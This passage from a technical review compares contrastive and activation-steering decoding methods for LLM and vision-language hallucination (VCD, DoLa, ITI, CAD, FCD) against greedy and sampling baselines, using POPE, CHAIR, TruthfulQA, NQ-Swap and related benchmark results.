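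The measured gain also depends on the baseline in a newer model. *Cross-Modal Attention Calibration for LVLM Hallucination Mitigation* includes POPE results for LLaVA-OneVision under both decoding rules. VCD gained 1.5 to 2.1 points under sampling, but only 0.03 to 0.76 under greedy decoding. On all three subsets, sampling with VCD scored below greedy decoding alone, as sampling with Delta did on TriviaQA. The paper's own method, which alters the model's attention as well as its logits, gained 0.35 to 1.31 points under greedy decoding.

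### Better evidence for a real correction

The most careful positive result concerns a variant of VCD that removes the image from the impaired run instead of adding noise to it. *BTS* (Shin, 2026) compared both variants with greedy decoding on the same questions. On the adversarial COCO subset, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 83.58% with greedy decoding, 84.50% with the image removed and 80.71% with the noisy image. The 0.92-point gain over greedy decoding is small but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004), according to a test that uses only the questions where the two methods' answers differ.

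Across three models and three subsets, removing the image was never worse than greedy decoding. It was significantly better in four of the nine cases after correction for multiple comparisons, though the subsets that benefited varied by model.

A general push towards "yes" might still explain part of this benefit. Yin and colleagues' two crude substitutes gained at most 0.1 points on the same subset with the same model, which counts against that explanation, but Shin's comparison does not include a fitted constant like the one Bendre and colleagues used. The benefit also did not carry over to captions. Neither variant reduced invented objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions, and removing the image significantly increased CHAIR-I.

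In *Beyond Logits*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) apply the contrast earlier, to the attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. Their method, attention contrastive decoding (ACD), strengthens weights that are higher in a clean run than in an impaired one and reduces those that are lower. ACD replaces the subtraction of logits and uses no cut-off, so the cut-off cannot be the source of its gains.

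Under greedy decoding with LLaVA-1.5, ACD had a lower CHAIR-I than the baseline (14.1 against 15.3) and higher recall (79.2 against 77.4). The higher recall rules out the possibility that ACD's captions simply mention fewer objects. However, the baseline is VCD, not the unmodified model. The sampled baseline in the same table has exactly the scores that the paper reports elsewhere for VCD (a CHAIR-I of 16.2, against 18.5 for the unmodified model). The result therefore shows that ACD does better than VCD under greedy decoding, which it could do without improving on the unmodified model if VCD makes captions worse.

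Greedy decoding scores from other studies suggest that ACD's lead over the unmodified model may be small. LLaVA-1.5 scored 50.5 on CHAIR-S and 14.1 on CHAIR-I with ACD. With plain greedy decoding, it scored 50.0 and 13.9 in the comparison by Bendre and colleagues, and 50.9 and 15.4 in *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026). The comparison is loose because the length limit on captions strongly affects CHAIR.

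Chen, Sun and colleagues also tested VCD without its cut-off. Under sampling, VCD lowered CHAIR-S from 54.1 to 53.4 without the cut-off and to 51.8 with it. Most of VCD's gain in their experiment therefore depended on the cut-off, which supports the critics.

*Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* used greedy decoding to rule out effects of sampling. Its proposed method had the lowest CHAIR-S and CHAIR-I of those tested with LLaVA-1.5, and the best accuracy on the adversarial POPE subset. This is stronger evidence than ACD's because the comparison included plain greedy decoding, but it concerns a different intervention and so does not support VCD.

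Contrastive methods also differ in how they affect false "yes" answers. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured true and false "yes" answers separately on LLaVA-style yes/no tests. VCD and SID raised both. AvisC, which builds its impaired run from the model's attention to the image, raised true "yes" answers from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered false ones from 8.1% to 7.0%. The researchers call this genuine suppression of hallucination.

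That conclusion requires a greedy baseline, because removing random errors also improves both figures. On the COCO random subset, Yin and colleagues' results imply that the cut-off alone raised true "yes" answers under sampling from 73.4% to 75.2% and lowered false ones from 6.2% to 4.4%. Chen, Li and colleagues avoid this problem in their main benchmark by comparing the logits of real and invented objects before any cut-off or sampling. On that benchmark, some methods consistently favoured the real objects, while others made large adjustments that also introduced errors. Strengthening the contrast helped some methods and hurt others.

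### Which claims survive the controls

The controls show that a gain under sampling is not enough to conclude that a method corrected the model's beliefs. They also contradict the more specific claim that VCD reduces invented objects. In all three models that Bendre and colleagues tested, VCD produced worse captions than the cut-off alone. Its gain on POPE under greedy decoding came with more false "yes" answers.

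These results do not support the broader conclusion of Yin and colleagues that the gains of contrastive decoding are "entirely unrelated" to reducing hallucination. That conclusion covers a family of methods, but the experiments tested only three. Shin's result shows that removing the image from the impaired run instead of adding noise to it, with nothing else changed, can turn a loss under greedy decoding into a small gain. Whether an impaired run is useful depends on which errors it contains, and noise in an image mostly makes a model overlook objects rather than invent them.

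## Do factuality methods for text beat greedy decoding and a simple temperature change?

DoLa and inference-time intervention, two factuality methods for text from 2023, initially had stronger evidence than VCD because their developers measured large gains over greedy decoding on early open models. A 2026 controlled study found no such gain from either method on a newer model. Methods that make a model follow a supplied passage improve greedy output, but they reduce a different kind of hallucination.

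### DoLa contrasts late layers with early ones

DoLa is contrastive decoding that uses an early layer of the same model in place of the impaired run. Its developers noticed that when LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta with 32 layers, predicts a name or a date, its prediction often keeps changing in the last few layers. Its predictions of words such as "was" or "the" usually settle much earlier. They reasoned that the late changes add factual knowledge, which contrasting the layers could amplify.

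To produce a token, DoLa goes through four steps:

1. It converts the output of several early layers into token probabilities.
2. It picks the early layer whose probabilities differ most from those of the last layer.
3. It applies the plausibility cut-off at 0.1, using the last layer's probabilities.
4. It scores each remaining token by the logarithm of its last-layer probability divided by its early-layer probability.

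For the earlier question about the capital of Washington State, the last layer might give Seattle a probability of 50% and Olympia 30%, while the early layer gives them 45% and 5%. The ratios of last-layer to early-layer probability are then 1.1 and 6, so greedy decoding with DoLa picks Olympia. But a wrong city with 6% in the last layer would also pass the cut-off, and if the early layer gave it 0.5%, its ratio would be 12 and DoLa would pick it instead. DoLa ranks the tokens that pass the cut-off as the general contrastive formula would with a very large a, so it can change the ranking far more than Delta does at a = 0.3.

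The *DoLa* tests of written answers on TruthfulQA, StrategyQA and GSM8K used greedy decoding both with and without the method, so reduced randomness can't explain the gains on these benchmarks. The gains must come from re-ranking, either by the contrast or by the repetition penalty that DoLa uses. Across four sizes of LLaMA, the gain was 1.0 to 4.0 points on StrategyQA and −0.3 to 2.8 points on GSM8K. *DoLa* used sampling only for a set of 80 chatbot questions, at T = 0.7.

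The gains were much larger on TruthfulQA. A judge model marks each written answer to its 817 questions as true or not and as informative or not. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative, so the main score is the share of answers that are both true and informative. In this table, false answers are those the judge did not mark as true.

| Model | False: greedy | False: DoLa | True and informative: greedy | True and informative: DoLa |
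|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 69.6 | 57.9 | 26.9 | 40.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 61.2 | 51.2 | 32.4 | 44.6 |
| LLaMA-33B | 37.5 | 43.6 | 31.7 | 49.1 |
| LLaMA-65B | 49.8 | 45.7 | 34.8 | 49.2 |

With the two smaller models, most of DoLa's gain came from fewer false answers. LLaMA-33B had the largest gain, 17.4 points, but gave more false answers with DoLa. It answered "I have no comment" 38.1% of the time without DoLa and 8.2% with it, and many of the extra answers were false. With LLaMA-65B, 4.1 of the 14.4 points came from fewer false answers, and the rest came from replacing uninformative ones. DoLa made the larger models answer more often, which is useful but isn't the same as reducing hallucination.

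TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, in which the model writes nothing and the score depends on the probabilities it gives to the listed answers. These scores can change without any change in what a user would read. The MC2 score is the share of probability on true answers. With LLaMA-7B, DoLa raised MC2 from 40.6 to 52.2 when its scores were converted back into probabilities at each token, and to 63.8 without that step. MC1, which measures only whether a true answer ranks first, hardly differed between the two versions (31.9 and 32.2, against 25.6 without DoLa).

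The multiple-choice gains have held up in later tests on similar models. In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) found that DoLa raised MC1 by 1.6 to 9.3 points on six models without instruction tuning. They also tried choosing the early layer based on the model's attention, which mostly improved MC2 but had mixed effects on MC1. Since they scored only listed answers, their results don't show whether text generated with greedy decoding would contain fewer false statements.

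### Inference-time intervention shifts internal activations

Inference-time intervention (ITI) acts earlier than DoLa, on the numbers a model computes before it produces logits. A model's attention heads carry information from one token to another. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) looked for heads whose activity differs between true and false statements. They ran 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA through LLaMA-7B, recorded every head's output at the last token, and trained a simple classifier on each head to tell true answers from false ones. Many of the classifiers did no better than chance, but the best one classified 83.3% of held-out pairs correctly.

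The method then picks the heads with the most accurate classifiers and changes their output at every generated token:

new output = old output + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the "truthful" direction for that head, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activity along that direction, and α sets the strength. The researchers compared two choices of θ, the direction found by the classifier and the direction from the head's average activity on false answers to its average on true ones. The shift passes through the remaining layers and changes the logits, so it can change which token ranks highest.

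The classifier was 40 points more accurate than the model's own answers, which the researchers took as a sign that the model has information it fails to use. The comparison favours the classifier, because judging a given answer is easier than producing one, and a classifier that guessed at random would be right about half the time.

Li, Patel and colleagues generated their TruthfulQA answers with greedy decoding. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA with light instruction tuning, ITI raised the share of true answers from 32.5% to 65.1%, and reduced randomness can't explain this gain either. However, the figure counts "I have no comment" as true, and stronger shifts made answers more truthful but less helpful. In the DoLa comparison on LLaMA-7B, 43.5% of answers were both true and informative with ITI, compared with 40.8% with DoLa and 26.9% with greedy decoding. ITI also learns its directions from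 TruthfulQA's own labels, and its gains on three other question sets were smaller.

### Sun's tests on instruction-tuned models

In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) examined how much such methods still help models that have been instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow requests. The study covers 15 methods, five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and three question sets: TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and HaluEval QA, which was built to test for hallucination. Most of the comparisons use Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TruthfulQA. The study first appeared in June 2026, and a later version adds tests with more judge models.

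That model already gave true and informative answers to 61.1% of the 817 TruthfulQA questions with greedy decoding, according to the main judge, Llama-3.3-70B. The original LLaMA models scored between 27% and 35% in the DoLa experiments, which used a different judge. The table shows the same measure for smaller sets of questions and compares each method with greedy decoding on the same questions.

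| Method | Questions | Greedy | Method | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, T = 0.3 | 100 | 59.0 | 61.0 | +2.0 |
| Sampling, top-p 0.5 | 100 | 59.0 | 61.0 | +2.0 |
| TRACE-LD | 100 | 59.0 | 60.0 | +1.0 |
| DoLa, best of seven settings | 200 | 61.0 | 60.0 | −1.0 |
| Contrastive decoding, a = 0.5 | 100 | 59.0 | 57.0 | −2.0 |
| ITI, best of four strengths | 100 | 58.0 | 56.0 | −2.0 |
| HiddenSteer | 200 | 56.5 | 52.5 | −4.0 |
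| LoRA | 100 | 59.0 | 49.0 | −10.0 |

TRACE-LD, HiddenSteer and LoRA are small trained add-ons to an otherwise unchanged model. Neither they nor the earlier methods beat the two simple sampling settings.

The 2-point gains from sampling are probably noise. On all 817 questions, T = 0.3 gained 1.0 point over greedy decoding, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to +3.5. It did better on 61 questions and worse on 53. Three repeated greedy runs on the first 100 questions scored 59, 61 and 58. So mild sampling and greedy decoding are about equally good here, and a method that can't beat one is unlikely to beat the other by much.

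Greedy decoding scored 61.0%, while DoLa scored between 58.0% and 60.0% in all seven settings, which differed in the early layers available for the contrast. All seven comparisons use the same 200 questions and the same greedy score, so they are not independent, but they make it less likely that a poor choice of layers caused DoLa's lower scores.

Contrastive decoding raised the share of true answers from 66% to 93% but lowered the share of informative answers from 69% to 61%, a large shift that its score does not show. In a separate sweep, increasing the contrast strength from 0.1 to 2.0 cut informative answers from 76% to 42%, while true answers stayed between 84% and 93%. Sun concludes that the method makes the model more cautious without making it more accurate. For a user who mainly wants to avoid false statements, the drop from 34 to 7 false answers per 100 could still be worth the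 loss of informative ones. The DoLa paper had reported a similar effect when contrasting LLaMA-33B with LLaMA-7B. True answers rose from 62.5% to 81.5%, but the model answered "I have no comment" more than 60% of the time.

TRACE-LD changed greedy output without improving it. The method adds learned corrections to the logits, and Sun trained it on 512 question-answer pairs from HaluEval. Across 2,946 generated tokens, it changed the choice of token 15.3% of the time. The changes were spread evenly across the answers, and more than half affected function words such as "the" and "of". There was no sign that the method targeted factual errors.

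The larger tests cover three question sets. They leave out DoLa and ITI, so the study doesn't show how either performs on TriviaQA.

| Method, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TruthfulQA | HaluEval QA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61.1 | 36.6 | 75.6 |
| Sampling, T = 0.3 | 62.1 | 36.4 | 76.2 |
| TRACE-LD | 59.1 | 30.8 | 74.2 |
| Step-by-step prompting | 73.0 (200 questions) | 56.0 (200 questions) | 81.2 |

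On the 500 TriviaQA questions, the model answered three more correctly with sampling at T = 0.3 than with greedy decoding, seven fewer with TRACE-LD, and 28 more when asked to reason step by step. TRACE-LD's only clear effect is a loss on HaluEval QA, with a 95% interval from −9.2 to −2.4.

Step-by-step prompting doesn't change the decoding rule, but it adds the model's written reasoning to the context from which it generates the answer. On the 200 TruthfulQA questions, it gained 12 points over a greedy score of 61.0. A concise version gained 14 points with answers less than half as long as the greedy ones, so longer answers can't fully explain the improvement. On TriviaQA, the gain was about 16 points for a model that scored 62.8 without it, 5.6 for Llama-3-8B and 2 for a model that already scored 90.

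### How far the null results go

Sun's results make it unlikely that DoLa's original gain of 12 to 17 points carries over to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but they don't rule out a smaller gain. With 200 questions, the 95% interval for TRACE-LD was 19 points wide, from −9.0 to +10.0. An interval of that width around DoLa's best result would include a gain of 8 points.

Implementation could also matter. Sun rewrote DoLa and ITI because DoLa's official code doesn't support Llama 3's architecture, and a rewrite may miss details that helped the original. The study also doesn't show whether instruction tuning removed the benefit. Tuning may already fix the errors that a change to the logits could fix, but testing this would require matched experiments on the same model before and after tuning.

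The results also depend on the judge. The original judge rated 61.1% of the greedy answers both true and informative, compared with 50.6% for Qwen-235B and 39.4% for GPT-6 Astra on the same answers. TRACE-LD showed no clear gain with any judge. Self-critique, in which the model revises its own first answer, gained 3.1 points on all 817 questions with the original judge and 2.7 with Qwen-235B, but lost 3.9 with GPT-6 Astra (95% interval −6.5 to −1.5).

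The judges disagree mostly about revisions that are longer than the first answer. The model could use up to 128 tokens for its first answer and 256 for the revision, and 595 of the first answers stopped mid-sentence. On the 408 longer revisions, the original judge's labels show a gain of 7.1 points, while GPT-6 Astra's show a loss of 7.4. On the 382 shorter ones, no judge's labels show a clear difference. A longer answer has more room for a false claim, and one false claim is enough for a strict judge to reject it. Human labels would be needed to tell which judge is right. The 12-point gain from step-by-step prompting on TruthfulQA rests on the original judge alone, because Sun could not recover those answers for the other judges to mark.

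### Following a passage against the model's memory

Greedy output is easier to improve when the prompt contains the answer, as Delta's gains on SQuAD suggested. A model may ignore a passage that contradicts what it learned in training. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a passage stating that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many World Cups Argentina has won, LLaMA still answered "Two", which was true when its training data was written.

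Their remedy was context-aware decoding (CAD), which is related to Delta but leaves the passage out of its impaired run and has no plausibility cut-off. For questions where the passage conflicts with the model's memory, they set a = 1 and used greedy decoding for both CAD and the baseline, so reduced randomness cannot explain those gains. For summaries, they set a = 0.5 and used top-p sampling at 0.9. CAD's reported 14.3% improvement in the factual consistency of news summaries was therefore measured against a sampled baseline, and some of it could come from reduced randomness.

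The hardest test is NQ-Swap, which takes passages from Natural Questions and replaces the answer with another name or date of the same type. The model is right if it gives the replacement. The table shows exact match under greedy decoding on both the swapped and the original passages.

| Model | Original: greedy | Original: CAD | Swapped: greedy | Swapped: CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 22.3 | 33.6 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
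| LLaMA-30B | 23.8 | 34.0 | 9.6 | 37.7 |
| Flan-T5-11B | 85.5 | 82.5 | 73.0 | 77.1 |

CAD more than tripled the scores of the LLaMA models on swapped passages. The instruction-tuned Flan-T5 gained only 4.1 points there and lost 3.0 on the original passages. Shi, Han and colleagues attribute that loss to Flan-T5 having been trained on Natural Questions.

These gains are in faithfulness to a given text, not in truth. Most answers that count as correct on NQ-Swap are false in the real world, so the test measures whether a model avoids claims that its source does not support. In practice, following the passage also makes answers more accurate when the passage is more reliable or more recent than what the model learned in training.

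### Why the contrast can re-rank answers here

CAD has access to information that DoLa and ITI lack. Let the passage effect be the difference between a token's logit with the passage and its logit without it. Then

logits with passage = logits from memory + passage effect

CAD's new logits = logits from memory + (1 + a) × passage effect

At a = 1, CAD doubles the influence of the passage and leaves the influence of memory unchanged. Suppose "Two" has a logit of 3 and "Three" has a logit of 0 without the passage, and the passage changes these to 2 and 1.5. Without CAD, greedy decoding still returns "Two". CAD doubles the changes of −1 and +1.5, so the logits become 1 and 3, and greedy decoding returns "Three".

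On these tests the right answer is whatever the passage supports, so amplifying the passage's influence tends to move the model towards that answer. Closed-book questions come with no passage. For these, DoLa relies on the assumption that changes in the late layers bring the model closer to the truth, and ITI relies on the assumption that a direction learned from labelled examples does the same for new questions.

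Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, measured the passage's effect directly on 200 NQ-Swap questions. They calculated the log ratio of the probability of the passage's answer to that of the memorised answer. When they removed the passage and reworded the instruction to match, the median drop in this log ratio ranged from 23.5 to 48.4 across six models. The difference that CAD amplifies therefore strongly favours the passage's answer.

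The same formula explains why CAD can do harm when the passage and the model's memory agree. A correct answer that already has a probability near 1 without the passage gains little from it, while other words in the passage can gain a lot. In one example, a passage about the film *I Love You, Man* lists "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". Asked who plays Zooey, the model correctly answered Rashida Jones without CAD but "Zooey Rice" with it.

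### Newer methods under greedy decoding

Lee, Park and Lim tried to keep CAD's benefit without the harm through factorized contrastive decoding (FCD), which uses two impaired runs. One keeps the passage but tells the model to ignore it, and the other keeps the instruction but replaces the passage with an unrelated one. FCD takes the difference between the normal logits and those of each impaired run, then adds the two differences to the normal logits with strengths of 1.0 and 0.5. The next table shows results under greedy decoding, averaged over Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The conflicting passages come from NQ-Swap and FaithEval, a multiple-choice test, and the ordinary passages come from three standard sets. Scores are accuracy on FaithEval and F1 elsewhere.

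| Method | Conflicting passages | Ordinary passages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 55.9 | 72.3 | 64.1 |
| CAD | 65.8 | 69.0 | 67.4 |
| AdaCAD | 61.0 | 72.4 | 66.7 |
| FCD | 66.6 | 74.6 | 70.6 |

AdaCAD weakens the contrast when the passage changes the model's predictions only slightly. It avoided CAD's loss on ordinary passages but kept only about half of CAD's gain on conflicting ones. FCD improved results on both kinds of passage, and its average gain of 6.5 points is well beyond what chance would explain.

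Without any contrast, the same two models averaged 63.6 under sampling and 64.1 under greedy decoding, so there was hardly any gap between them to close. FCD gained 6.7 points under sampling and 6.5 under greedy decoding.

Lee, Park and Lim also tested a lower temperature on its own, a control that the Delta experiment lacked. FCD multiplies the normal logits by 2.5, so even if its two impaired runs contributed nothing useful, it could sharpen the output as much as dividing the temperature by 2.5, which would give about 0.24 to 0.28 for the models they used. Sampling at T = 0.3 without any contrast raised the average over six models from 67.5 to 67.7, whereas FCD raised it to 71.5. Sharpening therefore explains very little of the gain.

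Part of FCD's gain may still come from answer format. Mistral-7B tends to answer in full sentences, and FCD shortened its answers to ordinary passages from 10.4 to 7.5 tokens under sampling, which raises F1 even if the facts stay the same. FCD also had the highest average under sampling when Mistral was excluded.

A simpler alternative is to tell the model to follow the passage even if it contradicts what the model learned in training. *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this strict prompt on the same five question sets, after retuning every method for greedy decoding. The tests used greedy decoding on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and two other models.

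| Method | Conflicting passages | Ordinary passages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 58.4 | 74.8 | 66.6 |
| Greedy with strict prompt | 61.9 | 74.7 | 68.3 |
| CAD | 63.3 | 71.4 | 67.3 |
| CAD with strict prompt | 66.7 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 70.8 | 77.1 | 73.9 |

The strict prompt gained more on average than CAD and needed only one run of the model per token. CAD gained about 4 points with Llama and Mistral but lost 1.7 with OLMo-2-13B and 3.4 with Yi-1.5-9B. FCD wasn't part of this comparison, but under sampling, adding it to a strict prompt gained another 6.5 points on NQ-Swap and 7.3 on FaithEval.

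Accept-or-Repair keeps the first answer if its words appear in the passage. Otherwise, it tries CAD and then a contrast with an instruction to ignore the passage, and returns the first answer that the passage contains. This avoids most of CAD's damage to correct answers. In the sampled experiments on ordinary passages, CAD turned 12.2% of correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 2.7% for sampling again and only 4 of 24,639 for Accept-or-Repair.

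Some of the method's 7.3-point gain under greedy decoding probably comes from matching text rather than from the contrast. On FaithEval, if the passage matches another option better, the method also blocks the option the model would choose from memory. Adding that rule to ordinary sampling, without any contrast, raised FaithEval accuracy from 63.6% to 74.5%. The contrast also contributes, because replacing the contrastive repairs with new answers sampled from the strict prompt lowered the overall sampled average by 3.0 points. Searching for the answer's words in the passage works for short factual answers, but a summary or an answer that combines several facts would need a different check.

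## When is greedy decoding the wrong baseline?

Greedy decoding is the right baseline when a user wants one short factual answer and can choose the decoding rule, but it is less suitable in other cases. Depending on the model and the task, greedy decoding scores anywhere from more than 25 points above sampling to slightly below it. Greedy output also sometimes repeats endlessly, and some companies no longer let users turn sampling off.

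### The gap on older models

In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared greedy decoding with the average of 16 to 128 sampled runs at T = 1 for seven chat models. The table summarises the gaps in points, and a negative gap means sampling did better.

| Test | Task | Smallest gap | Mean gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 5.5 | 15.8 | 26.7 |
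| Arena-Hard | Difficult technical requests | −0.1 | 3.9 | 7.6 |
| GSM8K | School maths | 0.7 | 3.8 | 11.5 |
| MMLU-Redux | Multiple-choice knowledge | −2.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| MixEval | Questions with short known answers | −0.2 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Simpler open-ended requests | −2.4 | −0.4 | 2.4 |

The gap between greedy decoding and sampling is largest where one wrong token can ruin a long answer, such as a computer program. Song and colleagues attribute the small gaps on MMLU-Redux and MixEval to the limited range of possible answers. The largest MMLU-Redux gap is uncertain because the paper reports two greedy scores for the same model, 64.4 and 61.0. With the lower score, sampling would have a small lead.

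Compared with these figures, the 12.88-point gap in the Delta experiment looks unusually large for short answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is closely related to the model Huang and Chen used, lost only 2.1 points on MixEval. The two benchmarks use different questions, and strict exact matching may also have widened the gap on TriviaQA.

The effect of sampling varies by type of request, even within one benchmark. On WildBench, which collects difficult requests from real users, switching from greedy decoding to sampling lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score by 8.1 points on coding but raised it by 0.2 on creative tasks. The decoding rule can also change which model scores higher. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2-7B was 0.2 points ahead of Llama-3-8B-Instruct under greedy decoding and 2.3 points behind under sampling.

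Song and colleagues found no consistent relation between model size and sensitivity to sampling. Among the Qwen2 models, the GSM8K gap was 17.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 26.6 at 1.5 billion and 11.5 at 7 billion.

One of their examples shows that a correct greedy answer can come from faulty reasoning. A boy's parents pay $60 for ten karate classes and won't sign him up again if the cost comes to more than $10 per class attended, so he can miss at most four. Qwen2-7B gave the right answer under greedy decoding and a wrong one in 89% of 128 samples. Its greedy solution subtracted a price of $6 from 10 classes, which happens to give 4.

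Shi and colleagues tuned each decoding method's settings for each dataset, with temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. On GSM8K, the base version of Llama-2-7B scored 13.9% with greedy decoding, 9.1% with top-k sampling and 16.3% with temperature sampling. Greedy decoding has no setting to tune, so this comparison slightly favours sampling. Still, it suggests that sampling loses accuracy when it adds too much randomness, and that a low temperature avoids most of the loss.

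The chat version of the model was less sensitive to the decoding rule. On MBPP, another programming test, the base model's scores ranged from 7.8% to 21.2% across 14 decoding methods, while the chat model's ranged from 16.0% to 21.6%. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the chat model's greater confidence. On GSM8K, the average entropy of its next-token probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, was 0.27, compared with 1.05 for the base model.

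Shi and colleagues' results on longer factual text do not favour greedy decoding either. They used FActScore, which splits a text into single facts and measures the share that are correct. Greedy decoding scored 44.7% and came 11th of 14 methods, behind beam search (47.8%) and four of the six sampling methods, the best of which scored 46.8%. The three best methods were deterministic, though, meaning they involve no random choice, and Shi and colleagues conclude that such methods tend to hallucinate less.

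Greedy decoding is plainly the wrong baseline for open-ended writing with the base model. Its continuations of news articles scored 40.1 on MAUVE, which measures resemblance to human text, while temperature sampling scored 95.4. For stories, the scores were 13.1 and 90.6. The greedy text was very repetitive, so a new method could beat it just by reducing repetition. The chat model's greedy text was much less repetitive but still scored lower than its temperature-sampled text.

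### Accuracy at rising temperatures

Fastowski and colleagues also compared how easily different kinds of facts are lost as temperature rises, using only questions that the models answered correctly at T = 0. For each question, they recorded the temperature at which fewer than half of ten answers were correct. This temperature was highest for numbers and places and lowest for people's names. The researchers suggest that this is because a name usually takes more tokens than a year, which gives sampling more chances to introduce an error. A question set with many names may therefore show a larger gap than one with many dates.

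The spread of the model's probabilities at T = 0 only roughly predicted when an answer would fail. The correlation averaged −0.48 for most models and −0.24 for GPT-4o-mini. Researchers have to measure the gap for each model and question set they want to know about.

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on 5,000 TriviaQA questions and 3,000 from Natural Questions, without selecting questions by whether the model could answer them. The models answered at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, and accuracy fell as the temperature rose for every model on both datasets. Cacioli gives figures only for the base version of Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, where accuracy fell from 59.2% at T = 0.1 to 33.6% at T = 2.0. Some of that fall came above T = 1, so the gap at ordinary settings must be smaller than 25.6 points.

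### What a fall in exact match means

Cacioli's scoring program accepted any listed answer or a very similar string. A human check of 1,200 responses found that the program missed 30.1% of the matches, which apparently means it rejected that share of the correct answers. Its false-match rate was only 1.3%. Incomplete lists of accepted answers caused 57% of the misses, wordy responses caused 32%, and answers just below the similarity threshold caused the rest.

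Cacioli argues that these misses do not affect comparisons between temperatures, because the same questions produce the same wordy answers at every temperature. This is doubtful, since one of the paper's main conclusions is that temperature changes the answers. The human check does not settle the matter, because Cacioli reports only one miss rate for the whole study. Cacioli also describes the 1,200 checked responses as a 5% sample, which is correct for the 24,000 responses at a single temperature but not for all 168,000.

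To see why this matters, let a be the true accuracy, m the share of correct answers that the program rejects, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

measured accuracy = a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × f

If m is 30.1% and f is 1.3% at every temperature, the measured fall from 59.2% to 33.6% corresponds to a true fall from 84% to 47%, or 37 points. If m instead rises from 20% at the lowest temperature to 40% at the highest, because hotter sampling produces more unusual wording, the true fall is from 74% to 55%, or about 19 points. The true fall could therefore be larger or smaller than the measured 25.6 points.

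Even the true accuracy does not give the rate of false statements, because some of the extra failures at T = 2 may be refusals or broken text rather than false statements.

### Little or no gap on some newer models

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, found almost no difference in recall between T = 0 and T = 1 on four recent open models. They wrote 1,094 questions about facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. A response counted as complete recall if it gave every documented answer and no wrong ones, and as failed recall if it gave no documented answers or any wrong one. At both temperatures, the models reasoned before answering from memory.

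| Model | Complete, T = 0 | Complete, T = 1 | Failed, T = 0 | Failed, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.81 | 16.00 | 26.69 | 27.79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.93 | 20.66 | 22.67 | 23.03 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.49 | 22.67 | 23.03 | 24.41 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.33 | 11.79 | 30.44 | 29.52 |

Complete recall differed by at most 0.46 points. Failed recall is closer to a measure of hallucination, although it also includes admissions of ignorance and responses that broke off. It was lower at T = 0 for three of the four models, by up to 1.37 points. The standard error of a single score is about 1.3 points, so chance could explain these differences.

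The test does not show why the gap is so small. Reasoning before answering may bring different samples to the same conclusion, and newer chat models may be more confident. The T = 1 condition was also less random than in Song and colleagues' tests, because Pan and colleagues changed only the temperature, and the usual settings for the Qwen and Gemma models include top-k and top-p limits. For GPT-OSS-120B, more reasoning raised complete recall by 12.89 points, so the amount of reasoning mattered far more than the temperature on this test.

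When the gap is this small, the choice of baseline hardly affects the result. A method that only makes sampling less random would have almost no loss to recover.

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 open models on questions about supplied documents at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. A program generated the documents from a database, so every correct answer was known in advance. Some questions were about people or details absent from the documents, so any specific answer to them was a fabrication. Roig does not say whether the models reasoned before answering.

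Each of the 90 configurations combined a model, a prompt length and a type of hardware. T = 0 had the best overall accuracy in 54 of them and the lowest fabrication rate in 42. Roig infers that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models. The counts do not support this, because they compare T = 0 with the best of three higher temperatures. If temperature had no effect, T = 0 would have the lowest fabrication rate in about a quarter of the configurations, or 22 or 23, rather than 42.

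The differences in fabrication were also small. Roig reports each model's fabrication rate at its most accurate setting and its lowest rate at any setting, both at the shortest prompt length of 32,000 tokens. These rates differ by less than one percentage point for 28 of the 35 models and by at most 3.5 points. Part of that difference is noise, since one model fabricated answers to 24.0% of these questions on one server and 21.6% on another of the same type, both at T = 0.

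Overall accuracy also varied little with temperature. At 32,000 tokens, the difference between a model's best and worst temperatures had a median of about 2 points, though it reached 7.9 for Llama 3.1 405B and 8.8 for Llama 3.2 3B. By comparison, the most and least accurate models were more than 70 points apart. Greedy decoding had a modest advantage on average in these results, but there were too many exceptions to assume the same for a new model.

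### When greedy output loops

Roig's strongest evidence against greedy decoding concerns responses that never end. Once a repeated phrase becomes the most probable continuation, greedy decoding keeps repeating it, whereas sampling can pick another token and break the loop. Roig counted the responses that reached the length limit, an indirect sign of looping. The table gives the percentages for four models with long prompts.

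| Model | Prompt length | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 tokens | 14.05 | 10.64 | 6.34 | 2.05 |
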